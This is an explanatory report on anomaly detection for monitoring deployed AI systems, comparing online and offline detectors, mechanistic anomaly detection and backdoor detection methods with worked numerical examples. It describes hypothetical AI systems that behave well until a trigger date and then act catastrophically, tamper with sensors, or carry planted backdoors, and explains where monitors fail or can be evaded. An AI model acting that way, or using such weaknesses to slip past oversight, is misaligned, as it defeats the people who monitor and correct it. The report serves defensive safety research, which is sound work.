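# Online and offline anomaly detection for deployed AI systems

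## The problem and the two settings

Anomaly detection means finding cases that depart from a normal pattern when nobody can fully describe the departures in advance. Engineers have long used it on card payments, network traffic and factory goods. AI safety researchers now apply it to deployed AI systems. A monitor flags outputs that seem to have arisen in an unusual way, so that a person or another program can inspect them, block them or shut the model down. Researchers call this online detection when the monitor checks each output as it appears, and offline detection when it looks for anomalies across a collection of many outputs. The two settings call for different methods, and the choice between them affects how many anomalies the monitor catches and how much harm can happen before it catches them.

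### Why the monitor has no examples

A monitor can be built by training a classifier to distinguish examples of the behaviour it should catch from examples of ordinary behaviour. But for the failures that worry safety researchers most, developers may have no examples of the bad behaviour. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, discussed a system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then does something catastrophic. If its developers train it only up to day 40, their records will contain no misbehaviour. Examples may also be missing because the behaviour is rare. By this report's own calculation, a system that misbehaves once in a billion runs has about one chance in a thousand of doing so during a million test runs. And if a system has tampered with the cameras and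 sensors through which people would notice the harm, the logs may contain examples that nobody can label.

Researchers cannot easily produce realistic examples either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings, and therefore tests its detector mainly on backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern in a picture.

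Anomaly detection fills the gap with examples of normal behaviour. Xu's illustration is a factory. Its owner has no list of the ways in which a widget can be bad but knows that the average widget is good, so she measures every widget and holds back any that lies more than a few standard deviations out on two or more measurements. For a deployed model, the task has these parts:

- a model, whose outputs the monitor must judge;
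- a trusted set T, a collection of inputs on which people take the model's behaviour to be normal;
- untrusted data U, the inputs that the model meets in deployment, some of which may lead to anomalies, with no labels to say which;
- an anomaly score s, a number for each case that is higher when the case looks less normal, and a threshold above which the monitor flags the case.

Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* calls the lack of labels a key challenge, because with labels the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

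Calling T "trusted" is an assumption that no step in the procedure tests. If T contains bad behaviour, the detector will learn it as normal. In Keenan and colleagues' version of the task, the defender has little more than T and a trained network, and doesn't know how the network was trained, on what data, or which anomalies to expect. Erik Jenner acknowledges that in practice a developer might have a few real anomalies, such as failed tampering attempts, or might build fake ones, and would certainly want to use them.

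### Unusual reasons

A model's output may look ordinary even when the way the model produced it should worry its developer. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2022, proposes looking for anomalies in how the output was produced. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.) In its example, cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. On the trusted set, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the reason for it changes. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect that change.

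Christiano also states the problem more abstractly. Let f be a model together with some numerical property of its output, for instance how safe the diamond appears to be. Over the trusted set, f(x) varies around its average E[f]. Given a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set. An input counts as an outlier if f handles it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is unusual. In Xu's example, a model that learned addition in training is given larger numbers than it has seen before. If it adds them by the same procedure, the case is not anomalous.

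This idea has no agreed formal definition. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center said that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". Erik Jenner writes that there is no generally accepted definition of "anomalous mechanisms" and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Four years after Christiano's proposal, Keenan and colleagues still write that the field lacks a principled way to tell whether normal or anomalous mechanisms produced an output.

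In the meantime, researchers replace "reasons" with something measurable. They take features of the model's internal processing, most often its activations (the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input), and treat a case as anomalous when its features lie far from those of the trusted set. They then test the method on models in which they have planted a second mechanism, so they can check the detector's results against whether the trigger was present. Success on such a test is good evidence that the detector finds planted mechanisms, but it is unclear how well this carries over to realistic cases. Erik Jenner considers it a serious concern that every benchmark with a known answer may be a bad proxy for those cases.

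A genuine anomaly may also be harmless. Filan puts two problems to Xu. A system that plans from the start to behave until day 50 might turn on its users by the same reasoning it used on day 3, leaving no anomaly to find. A helpful system might also meet a new situation with a response it has never needed before, which would be anomalous but harmless. On the first problem, Xu answers that any full explanation of the system's good behaviour in training must include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails. This rule also raises an alarm whenever something constant in training changes for innocent reasons, as when a model trained on dates up to 2023 first meets the year 2024. Similarly, in the vault example, if the training data contain no attempted robberies, a detector may treat a clever defence of the diamond as suspiciously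 as tampering. A flag is therefore a reason to look at a case, and the monitor is useful only if someone has the capacity to look at everything it flags.

### Which data the score may use

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested detectors on "quirky" language models, which were fine-tuned to answer as accurately as possible when one kind of name appeared in the prompt and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when another kind did. It described the two settings by their purpose, then defined them in its experiments by the data each detector received. Online detectors were trained on the trusted set and then applied to new test cases. Offline detectors received the trusted set and the test cases together, with each case labeled by the set it came from. Neither kind of detector received labels showing which cases were anomalous.

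An online score has the form s(x; T), where x is the case and T is the trusted set. An offline score has the form s(x; T, U), so it may also depend on the untrusted collection U.

The extra argument changes what a score can register. Once the developer has chosen T and fitted the detector, a given input always receives the same online score, whatever else the model handled that day. An offline score depends on the company a case keeps. Suppose that 200 outputs in a log of 10,000 are each slightly odd in exactly the same way. An online detector gives all 200 the same unremarkable score, while an offline detector can pick up a cluster in the log that the trusted set lacks. (Whether anomalies do cluster like this depends on how many anomalous modes, or distinct kinds of anomalous operation, the model has.)

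### Deadlines and stakes

In ordinary use, "online" and "offline" also suggest how soon a verdict is due and how bad it would be to miss a single case. Both can vary independently of the data, as a few deployments invented for this report show.

| Deployment | Data behind the score | Verdict due | Is one miss tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector fitted to T screens the commands of an agent that can delete backups | T | Before each command runs | No |
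| A detector fitted to T runs over last month's chat logs | T | Weeks later | Usually |
| A detector refitted every night on the day's traffic screens the next day's outputs | T and earlier U | On arrival | Depends on the outputs |
| An audit analyses last month's chat logs as a whole | T and all of U | Weeks later | Usually |

The detector refitted every night can reasonably be classed as both offline, because of the data it uses, and online, because of its deadline.

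How much harm one miss can do depends on the deployment. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. In the formal version, ρ is a bound on the difference any single output can make to the value of the outcome, and k is the latency, the number of steps before a model trained on the latest data can take over. Over N decisions, the goal is to stay within O(ρk√N) of what an aligned model would have achieved, which means the gap grows no faster than ρk times the square root of N. The product ρk is the damage that can occur before retraining takes effect, and the bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If a model gives 20,000 answers between retrainings and each can do at most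 $2 of harm, ρk is $40,000. If an agent can do $50 million of harm in one action, ρk is at least $50 million even with retraining after every decision (both figures are this report's own). A failure like the agent's is high-stakes, meaning that a small number of worst-case actions decides the outcome.

Developers have some control over this. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, then the developers reset the datacentre. They argue that this is plausibly a low-stakes context, provided that the isolation is secure. Disaster is still possible even when each decision is low-stakes. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through a thousand tiny changes,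 none of which humans understand.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) describe offline detection as suited to developers who are content to improve step by step. These developers collect anomalous cases as they arise and use them to improve the detector, which reduces how often the anomalous behaviour occurs. They describe online detection as suited to the harder, high-stakes problem of catching the behaviour the first time it arises in deployment. Erik Jenner also links online detection to high stakes, listing "high-stakes (online) backdoor detection" as a research direction.

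The pairing makes sense because when a new kind of anomaly first occurs, the untrusted data collected so far contain no other example of it. Those data can at most improve the detector's model of normal traffic. But the analogy is rough, as Johnston and colleagues say, and their experiments vary only the data. The offline detectors scored the same test cases they had learned from, so the results measure how well a detector finds anomalies in a batch already collected. They don't measure how much the behaviour would decline afterwards.

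Research on data streams uses "online" in another sense. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) defines online anomaly detection as deciding, at each time step, whether the newest item in a stream is anomalous. This definition only restricts when the decision is made, but the methods in that field usually keep learning as well. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review, calls an algorithm offline if it has the whole dataset at training time and online if it learns from one sample after another. The benchmark study *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026) describes streaming models as having an update mechanism that lets them follow changes in the data over time. A survey, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), separates online inference, which means judging each time step as it arrives,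 from online training, which means adjusting the model's parameters as data stream in. It requires only online inference for a method to count as online.

A detector that updates itself on unlabelled traffic uses untrusted data, so its score no longer has the form s(x; T). If anomalies keep arriving, it can also gradually come to treat them as normal, a risk that a detector fixed to the trusted set avoids.

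### Error rates and distribution shift

An example invented for this report introduces the measures that researchers use to compare detectors. Suppose a detector gives four normal cases scores of 10, 20, 30 and 60, and two anomalies scores of 50 and 80. With a threshold of 40, the monitor flags both anomalies and one of the four normal cases. Its false positive rate, the share of normal cases that it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 70 reduces the false positive rate to zero, but the monitor then misses the anomaly that scored 50.

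AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has eight pairs of one anomaly and one normal case. The anomaly scores higher in all but one, where it scores 50 and the normal case scores 60, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how rare anomalies are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but insufficient for deciding whether to deploy one.

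A larger trusted set can lower the false positive rate. Xu, in the interview with Filan, considers a monitor that flags every mechanism absent from a trusted set of a million cases. If new cases come from the same distribution, he argues, the false positive rate should be of the order of one in a million, since a normal mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared in the set. This works when there are few rare normal mechanisms. If a tenth of normal traffic were spread over 100,000 of them, each with a probability of one in a million, about 3.7% of normal cases would involve a mechanism missing from the trusted set (this report's own calculation).

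The normal part of the untrusted data often comes from a different distribution than the trusted set. This difference is called distribution shift. In the small example, suppose that users start to ask harder questions and every normal score rises by 25, to 35, 45, 55 and 85, while the anomalies stay at 50 and 80. At the threshold of 40, the false positive rate rises from 25% to 75%. The AUROC falls from 0.875 to 0.625.

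Experimenters sometimes create such shifts deliberately. Johnston and colleagues drew their trusted cases from the easiest quarter of each dataset and their test cases from the hardest quarter, and used different names in the prompts for the two sets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the shift was larger than they intended. Over 99% of the correct labels were "true" in the trusted cases, and over 99% were "false" in the test cases.

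EleutherAI could see a shift directly in one model's activations on questions about city populations. One direction in the activations separated the anomalous cases from the normal ones, and another separated the trusted cases from the normal test cases. A detector that measures plain distance from the trusted set treats displacement along either direction as abnormal. An offline detector has the test cases and can find both directions, but it can't determine which one separates the anomalies just from knowing which set each case came from.

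## Detecting an anomaly as it occurs

The developer finishes building an online detector before the first anomaly occurs. They run the model on the trusted set, record features of its processing, fit a description of "normal" to those features and choose a threshold. The detector therefore gives the first anomaly of a kind the same score as an identical hundredth one, and it works just as well if the anomaly never recurs.

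The developer has to choose the trusted set, the threshold and the features without having seen an anomaly. The trusted set has to cover normal use, because the detector will flag any ordinary kind of request that the set lacks. The threshold is chosen on trusted cases but also has to work in deployment. Anomalies have to differ from trusted cases in the features the detector uses. EleutherAI tested its quirky models using either activations or estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affects the answer. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the same anomaly score did little better than chance with activations (AUROC 0.57) but did well with the estimated effects (0.91). Activations worked well on most of the other datasets. A developer with only a trusted set could not have known which features would suit which anomaly.

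### Distance from the trusted mean

Mahalanobis distance describes "normal" by an average and a spread. Let x be the list of features for one case, μ the mean of those features over the trusted set, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose that the owner of Xu's widget factory measures the length and weight of her trusted widgets (the numbers are this report's own). She rescales both measurements to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and finds a correlation of 0.8, since longer widgets are usually heavier. Two new widgets then arrive, one with length 2 and weight 2, and the other with length 2 and weight −2. Both are 2.8 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but the first is simply large, while the second is unusually light for its length. D² is (4 +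 4 − 6.4)/0.36, or about 4.4, for the first widget and (4 + 4 + 6.4)/0.36, or 40, for the second.

It helps to split D² into one term per direction. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. If λᵢ is the variance of the trusted set along the i-th direction and lᵢ is how far the new case lies from the mean along it, then

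D²(x) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d,

where d is the number of features. The widgets vary a lot from small to large (variance 1.8) and little in how long they are for their weight (variance 0.2). The large widget has l² = 8 in the first direction and the light one has l² = 8 in the second, which gives 8/1.8 ≈ 4.4 and 8/0.2 = 40 again. Dividing by the variances has the same effect as whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that the trusted set has variance 1 in every direction, and then measuring ordinary distance.

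The score takes little compute, since a new case needs only one pass through the model and some matrix arithmetic. But the developer has to estimate μ and Σ from the trusted cases, and with many features the estimates fit those cases too closely. With 10,000 trusted cases and 4,096 normally distributed features, the trusted cases have an average D² of 4,096, while new normal cases from the same distribution average about 6,900 (this report's calculation). A threshold chosen on the cases used for fitting would flag almost every new case, so the developer needs to choose it using trusted cases held back from fitting. With fewer trusted cases than features, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so the developer has to discard some directions or add a little artificial variance to all of them.

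Mahalanobis distance also works best when the trusted features form an elliptical cloud, as normally distributed data do, but the features of image models often don't. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) link the method's uneven performance across models to large differences in the length of the feature vectors. In their tests on 44 models, dividing each vector by its length before fitting consistently improved detection.

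### Keeping only some directions

Activations usually vary far more along a few principal components than along the rest. A common variant of Mahalanobis distance keeps only the terms for these top components, on the theory that the others are mostly noise. This makes the score more sensitive to anomalies along the top components, but it cannot detect anomalies along the remaining components.

In at least one experiment, the discarded directions detected anomalies better than the ones that were kept. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as anomalies. The first nine of its 512 components held about 70% of the variance. A distance computed from those nine had an AUROC of 0.88, while one computed from the other 503 had 0.94, as good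 as the full distance. The 503 low-variance components were of little use for the network's own task, since a classifier restricted to them was right 20.5% of the time, against 94.1% for one restricted to the first nine.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite. Their normal cases were photographs from 100 classes, and their anomalies were photographs from a similar collection with ten classes. The anomalies stood out along the 120 components with the largest variance and looked like normal cases along the rest. A plausible reason for the disagreement is that house numbers look nothing like the photographs in Kamoi and Kobayashi's training data, while the anomalies in the second experiment closely resembled the normal cases. The directions that vary most in the trusted set do not determine where an anomaly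 will appear. On the quirky models, EleutherAI got a lower average AUROC from the top components than from the full distance.

### Neighbours and random cuts

A case can have a small Mahalanobis distance even if it resembles no trusted case. Suppose the trusted cases have one feature, with values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one group and 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 in another (this report's own example). A new case at 61, the mean of all ten values, gets a distance of zero, the most normal score possible, although the nearest trusted case is 39 away. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) contains a similar example on a sphere. It instead uses a measure that, under certain conditions, equals the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest trusted case.

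The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and three colleagues proposed in 2000, also relies on a data point's neighbours, and it accounts for some regions being more crowded than others. It works in four steps.

1. Find the k trusted cases nearest to the new case.
2. For each of these neighbours, take either its distance from the new case or its distance from its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This is the reachability distance, and it keeps very small gaps from dominating the result.
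3. Average the reachability distances. The local density of the new case is 1 divided by this average.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of the new case.

A result near 1 means that the new case is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. In the example, take k = 2 and a new case at 9, which is 5 away from the nearest trusted case. Its reachability distances are 5 and 6, with an average of 5.5. The same average for each of its neighbours, at 3 and 4, is 1.5, so the local outlier factor is 5.5/1.5, or about 3.7. A new case at 145 is also 5 away from the nearest trusted case, but its factor is only about 1.2, because trusted cases in that region lie 10 apart. The case at 61 that Mahalanobis distance missed has a factor of about 2.9. The drawback is that the detector has to store the features of the whole trusted set, as EleutherAI's did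 for each layer, and search them for every new case.

An isolation forest detects outliers with many random decision trees and doesn't use distances. To grow a tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of trusted cases, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. It then splits each part again in the same way. An outlier usually takes fewer splits to isolate than a case surrounded by others. To score a new case, the detector sends it down every tree and averages the number of splits it passes through, h. The score is 2 to the power −h/c, where c is the average number of splits expected for the sample size used. For samples of 256, c is about 10.2, so a case that passes through ten splits on average scores about 0.51 and a case that passes through four scores about 0.76. EleutherAI used forests of 20 trees,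 fitted to the activations of each layer on the trusted set.

### Comparing losses under altered weights

Adversaries can evade detectors based on activations, which is one reason Keenan and colleagues designed an online score that doesn't use activations. Their score measures whether the model's output on a new case depends on its weights in the same way as its outputs on trusted cases do. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. If someone slightly damages the weights it uses to recognise wings, the network will do worse on most pictures of aeroplanes. If the network labels a picture "aeroplane" only because of a backdoor trigger, damage to different weights will affect that label.

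The procedure needs a loss, a number that is higher when the model gives a particular output a lower probability. It runs as follows.

1. Divide the trusted cases into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set T.
2. Run the unaltered model on every reference case and every new case, and record what it outputs. These outputs take the place of correct answers, which nobody has for new cases.
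3. Starting from the trained weights, change the weights in many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on the sampling set, a pull back towards the trained weights and some random noise.
4. After each step, compute the loss of the altered model on the output recorded for each case. Over all steps, this gives every case x a list of losses, L(x).
5. Correlate the list for each new case with the list for each reference case, and average.

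With a minus sign so that higher means less normal, the score is

s(x; T) = −(1/|T|) × the sum over all z in T of Corr(L(x), L(z)),

where |T| is the number of reference cases. Cases with weak correlations get high scores, and the monitor flags them. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the losses of anomalous cases tend to swing more widely when the weights change, and these swings can dominate a covariance. For image classifiers they also use a version that averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal picture of a cat needs to resemble only the trusted cats.

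They explain why this should work in terms of sharp and flat directions in the space of weights. A small change to the weights in a sharp direction greatly changes the model's loss on trusted cases, while one in a flat direction barely changes it. If a backdoor worked mainly through sharp directions, it would harm the model's ordinary performance, and standard tests would probably reveal it. A hidden mechanism should therefore sit mostly in flat directions. In a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to check this directly, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient for clean cases, compared with 1,605 for backdoored ones.

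This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a tiny model. The theory predicts detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this network it was only 1.15. Keenan and colleagues say that larger models may behave differently. The argument also applies only to mechanisms separate from those that produce ordinary performance. If a system turned against its users through the same reasoning it had always used, as in Filan's objection, its losses might still correlate well with the trusted ones.

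The method needs few reference cases. In one test on an image model, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.99, and using more than 250 helped little. The method also tolerated some mistakes in the reference set. When 5% of the reference cases contained the same trigger as the anomalies, the AUROC of the averaged score fell from 0.98 to 0.93, but it hardly changed when they contained a different trigger.

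The main drawback of functional attribution, as Keenan and colleagues call their approach, is the amount of computation it needs. A detector based on activations needs one pass through the model for each new case. Functional attribution needs one pass for every new case and every reference case after each change to the weights, plus a gradient computation at each step. With 1,000 steps on Gemma 2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it took about 12 seconds per case on one H100 processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. A test on an image model suggests that 250 steps may be enough, which would cut these times to roughly a quarter.

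So the score is online in the data it uses, but it is slow for a monitor that must return a result before an agent's next command runs. For language models, scoring can't start until the model has finished its output, because the loss is computed on the words the model generated. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based monitor that needs little compute to pick out suspicious cases, then applying their method to those.

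### Not knowing in which direction to look

Detectors that measure distance in feature space have to allow for anomalies in every direction, because the developer doesn't know which direction the next one will take. When there are thousands of features, allowing for every direction can hide even a large anomaly. The following example, constructed for this report, shows how large the effect can be.

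In an idealized example, a detector uses 4,096 features, the number of activations that each layer of Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B outputs for each word or word fragment. The features are whitened and normally distributed, and the developer knows the trusted mean and covariance exactly. Anomalies have the same distribution, shifted by 6 standard deviations in one direction. Only about one normal case in a billion lies that far out in that direction.

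For a normal case, D² is the sum of 4,096 squared random numbers, each of which averages 1. The sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.5. The shift adds 6² = 36 to the mean, so anomalies average 4,132, with a standard deviation of about 91.3. The detector is trying to pick up a difference of 36 in a number that varies by about 90 from case to case anyway. Treating both sums as normally distributed gives

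AUROC ≈ Φ(36/√(90.5² + 91.3²)) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose now that the developer knew the direction and used only each case's position along it. These positions would have mean 0 for normal cases and mean 6 for anomalies, with standard deviation 1 for both. The AUROC would be Φ(6/√2), which is above 0.9999. The anomalies are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference in AUROC comes from knowing the direction.

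For a shift of δ standard deviations among d features, the AUROC of the squared distance is approximately Φ(δ²/(2√(d + δ²))). A shift of 6 standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 0.97 with 64 features, 0.85 with 256 and 0.71 with 1,024. Reaching 0.95 with 4,096 features would take a shift of almost 15 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 if the direction of the shift were known and the detector measured only along it.

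Guessing a direction doesn't help, since a random one typically captures only about 0.09 standard deviations (6/64) of the shift. Keeping ten components works better on average, with an AUROC above 0.99 if the shift lies among them and exactly 0.5 otherwise. The direction also can't be identified from the new case alone. Normal cases lie about 64.0 units from the mean and anomalies about 64.3, so every case is far from the mean in some direction. Finding which direction matters requires a collection of similar anomalies.

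The other feature-space scores have much the same difficulty. The squared distance between two normal cases averages 8,192 and varies by about 181, while the squared distance between an anomaly and a normal case averages 8,228. The anomaly's neighbours are therefore hardly farther away than a normal case's, which hampers the local outlier factor. In an isolation forest with samples of 256, each tree usually stops after eight cuts, so a case passes at most 160 cuts in 20 trees. If the shift affects only one of 4,096 features, the chance that any of those cuts uses that feature is at most about 4%.

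Experiments show the same effect, though real features are neither whitened nor independent. Ren and colleagues simulated data in which anomalies differed from normal cases in just one dimension, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.83. On their photographs, the many uninformative components outweighed the 120 useful ones in the total distance, and the AUROC was 0.75. To correct for this, they took the distance to the nearest class and subtracted the distance to a background distribution fitted to all the training data without class labels. The contributions from directions that don't distinguish the classes then nearly cancel. This raised the AUROC to 1.00 in the simulation and 0.81 on the photographs.

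The remedy depends on the normal data having more than one class, and on the anomaly appearing in directions that separate those classes. With a single normal class, the two distances are the same, so their difference is always zero. Johnston and colleagues found in preliminary tests on quirky models that a simplified version of the remedy did worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Johnston and colleagues also examined how the performance of Mahalanobis distance varied with the separation between normal and anomalous activations, measured as the squared distance between the two averages divided by the variance summed over all directions. No detector performed well where this ratio was below 0.01. In the example with 4,096 features, the ratio is about 0.009. The agreement is partly luck, because real activations have most of their variance in a few directions, but it suggests that the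 example isn't unusually pessimistic.

### When normal use changes

Distribution shift increases the Mahalanobis distance of normal cases in the same way that an anomaly's deviation increases its distance. If normal cases move by m standard deviations in one direction, their average squared distance, D², rises by m². In the example with 4,096 features, a shift of 6 standard deviations would raise the average D² of normal cases by 36, the same increase as for anomalies.

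A slight change in every direction can do more damage. Suppose the developer sets a threshold that flags 1% of normal cases, and the variance of normal activations then grows by 5% in every direction, perhaps because users have become more diverse. The average D² of normal cases rises by about 205 points, almost six times as much as the anomaly adds. The monitor now flags about 46% of normal cases (this report's own calculation).

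The effect on the AUROC depends on whether the anomalies also change. If they come from the same new traffic and also spread out by 5%, the AUROC stays near 0.61, so a developer who tracked only the AUROC would have no warning that the threshold had failed. If the anomalies stay as they were while normal use spreads out, the AUROC falls to about 0.10, meaning normal cases usually look more anomalous than the anomalies.

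A severe shift doesn't always ruin detection. In Johnston and colleagues' data, the questions about city populations had as extreme a shift as SciQ. The correct label was "true" for all the easy normal cases they checked and for none of the hard ones in the test. On Mistral 7B, their detectors still did well on the population questions but were close to chance on SciQ.

Functional attribution doesn't rely on a direction in activation space, so it can't fail by missing one, but distribution shift can still affect it. Keenan and colleagues report that a modified version of their score can detect pictures from outside the training distribution, which they present as a further use of the method. In a deployed monitor, this means that unfamiliar but legitimate inputs can also raise the score. The most direct remedy for any online detector is to add the new kinds of input to the trusted set and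 refit the detector, but someone must first check that the model behaves normally on them.

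## Detecting anomalies in a collected batch

A collected batch can supply the direction that an online detector lacks. If the batch contains a group of similar anomalies, comparing it with the trusted set can show which direction they lie in. The detector can then score every case along that direction.

To detect anomalies in a collected batch, the developer has to store the cases. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each. Storing the activations for one word of each output takes about 260 kilobytes per output at two bytes per number, or 260 gigabytes for a million outputs (this report's calculation). Storing only the inputs and outputs takes far less space, but the developer then has to rerun the same version of the model to recover the activations.

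Detecting anomalies in a collected batch requires that it be acceptable to act on them some time after they occur. The anomalies also have to recur, because a detector can learn little from a batch in which each one is of a different kind. The normal cases in the batch have to resemble the trusted set, which is hard to check because nobody has labelled them.

### Why unlabelled cases help

A detector can learn about anomalies from a batch even when nobody knows which cases are anomalous, because the batch contains more cases of the anomalous kind than we would expect from the trusted set.

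Let ε be the share of the batch that is anomalous. Let p_N(x) be the density of normal cases at x, which measures how common cases like x are among them, and let p_A(x) be the density of anomalies. The density of the batch is a mixture of the two:

p_U(x) = (1 − ε) p_N(x) + ε p_A(x).

If the trusted set has the same distribution as the normal cases, then p_T = p_N, and dividing by it gives

p_U(x)/p_T(x) = (1 − ε) + ε × p_A(x)/p_N(x).

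Since ε is the same for every case, the ratio on the left rises whenever p_A(x)/p_N(x) rises. Ranking cases by how much more common they are in the batch than in the trusted set therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how much more common they are among anomalies than among normal cases. The developer can estimate the first ratio from the data without the labels needed to estimate the second.

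*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) uses this argument to turn anomaly detection into ordinary classification. The developer trains a classifier to tell batch cases from trusted cases, which requires no manual labeling because the source of each case is already known. An ideal classifier's estimate of the probability that a case came from the batch rises with p_U/p_T, so it ranks the anomalies correctly without training on any labeled ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on p_A/p_N misses the fewest anomalies at a given false positive rate. A threshold on p_U/p_T is equivalent, and the developer needs to know only that ε is greater than zero, not its value.

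In the earlier log of 10,000 outputs, 200 have the same oddity. If 1% of normal outputs also have it (the figures are this report's own), about 98 of the log's 9,800 normal outputs will, bringing the total to about 298. That is 2.98% of the log, compared with 1% of the trusted set, a ratio of 2.98. For all other outputs the ratio is 0.98. With equal numbers of trusted and batch cases, an ideal classifier would give an odd output a 75% probability of coming from the batch and any other output a 49% probability. Neither probability is close to certainty, but the odd outputs rank highest.

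If the classifier is a large neural network, it could memorise each case in the batch, which would make its scores useless for ranking the cases. One way to avoid this is to score each case with a classifier trained on other cases.

Most online detectors flag cases where the trusted density is low. Blanchard and colleagues point out that, by the same argument, this is optimal only if anomalies are spread evenly over the region where normal cases occur. Such a detector can do arbitrarily badly if the anomalies are concentrated where normal cases are common. A single anomaly there looks normal, but many of them make the batch denser in that region than the trusted set, which an offline detector can pick up.

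The advantage shrinks as anomalies become rarer. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for classifiers of limited flexibility, the miss rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most a constant times (e_T + e_U)/ε. The terms e_T and e_U are the errors from having finitely many trusted and batch cases, and they shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. If anomalies are ten times rarer, the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as much data. This is a worst-case bound, so a particular detector may need much less data.

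If the batch contains no anomalies, the classifier has to separate two identical distributions and can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial cases to the batch, scattered evenly over the range of possible values. Real anomalies, if there are any, outnumber the artificial ones and determine what the classifier learns. Otherwise, the classifier learns to flag cases in regions where trusted cases are rare, as an online detector would. It is unclear how well this would work with thousands of features, because almost all the artificial cases would land far from any real one.

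### Fitting normal distributions

Johnston and colleagues estimated the density ratio for their quirky models without training a classifier. They fitted one multivariate normal distribution to the trusted activations and another to the batch, then compared the probability that each gives to a case. For normal distributions, the logarithm of the ratio is

log(p_U(x)/p_T(x)) = ½(D_T²(x) − D_U²(x)) + a constant,

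where D_T is the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set and D_U is the Mahalanobis distance from the batch, each using its own mean and covariance. A case scores high if it is far from the trusted set but not unusual for the batch. In directions where the two sets have the same mean and variance, the two distances cancel.

This cancellation helps in the earlier example, where anomalies lie 6 standard deviations out in one of 4,096 directions and plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only 0.61. Suppose 5% of a batch is such anomalies. In the direction of the shift, the batch has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 2.71, while the trusted set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With perfect estimates, the other directions cancel out of the score, and the AUROC is above 0.999.

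In practice, the estimates are far from perfect. The detector needs two covariance matrices, and with 4,096 features, each contains about 8.4 million different numbers. Johnston and colleagues had few cases compared with the number of features, so they first projected the data onto the directions in which the trusted cases vary. With 1,000 trusted cases, there are at most 999 such directions. After the projection, the score ignores any movement of the activations in a direction where the trusted cases don't vary, even though anomalies of this kind should be the easiest to notice.

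The distribution fitted to the batch also describes normal and anomalous cases together. A Gaussian mixture model is meant to separate them. Johnston and colleagues fitted one as follows.

1. Start with the same two normal distributions, one fitted to the trusted set and one to the batch.
2. For each batch case, compute how probable it is under each distribution, and divide its membership between them accordingly.
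3. Refit the distributions, counting each case in proportion to its membership.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the distributions stop changing.

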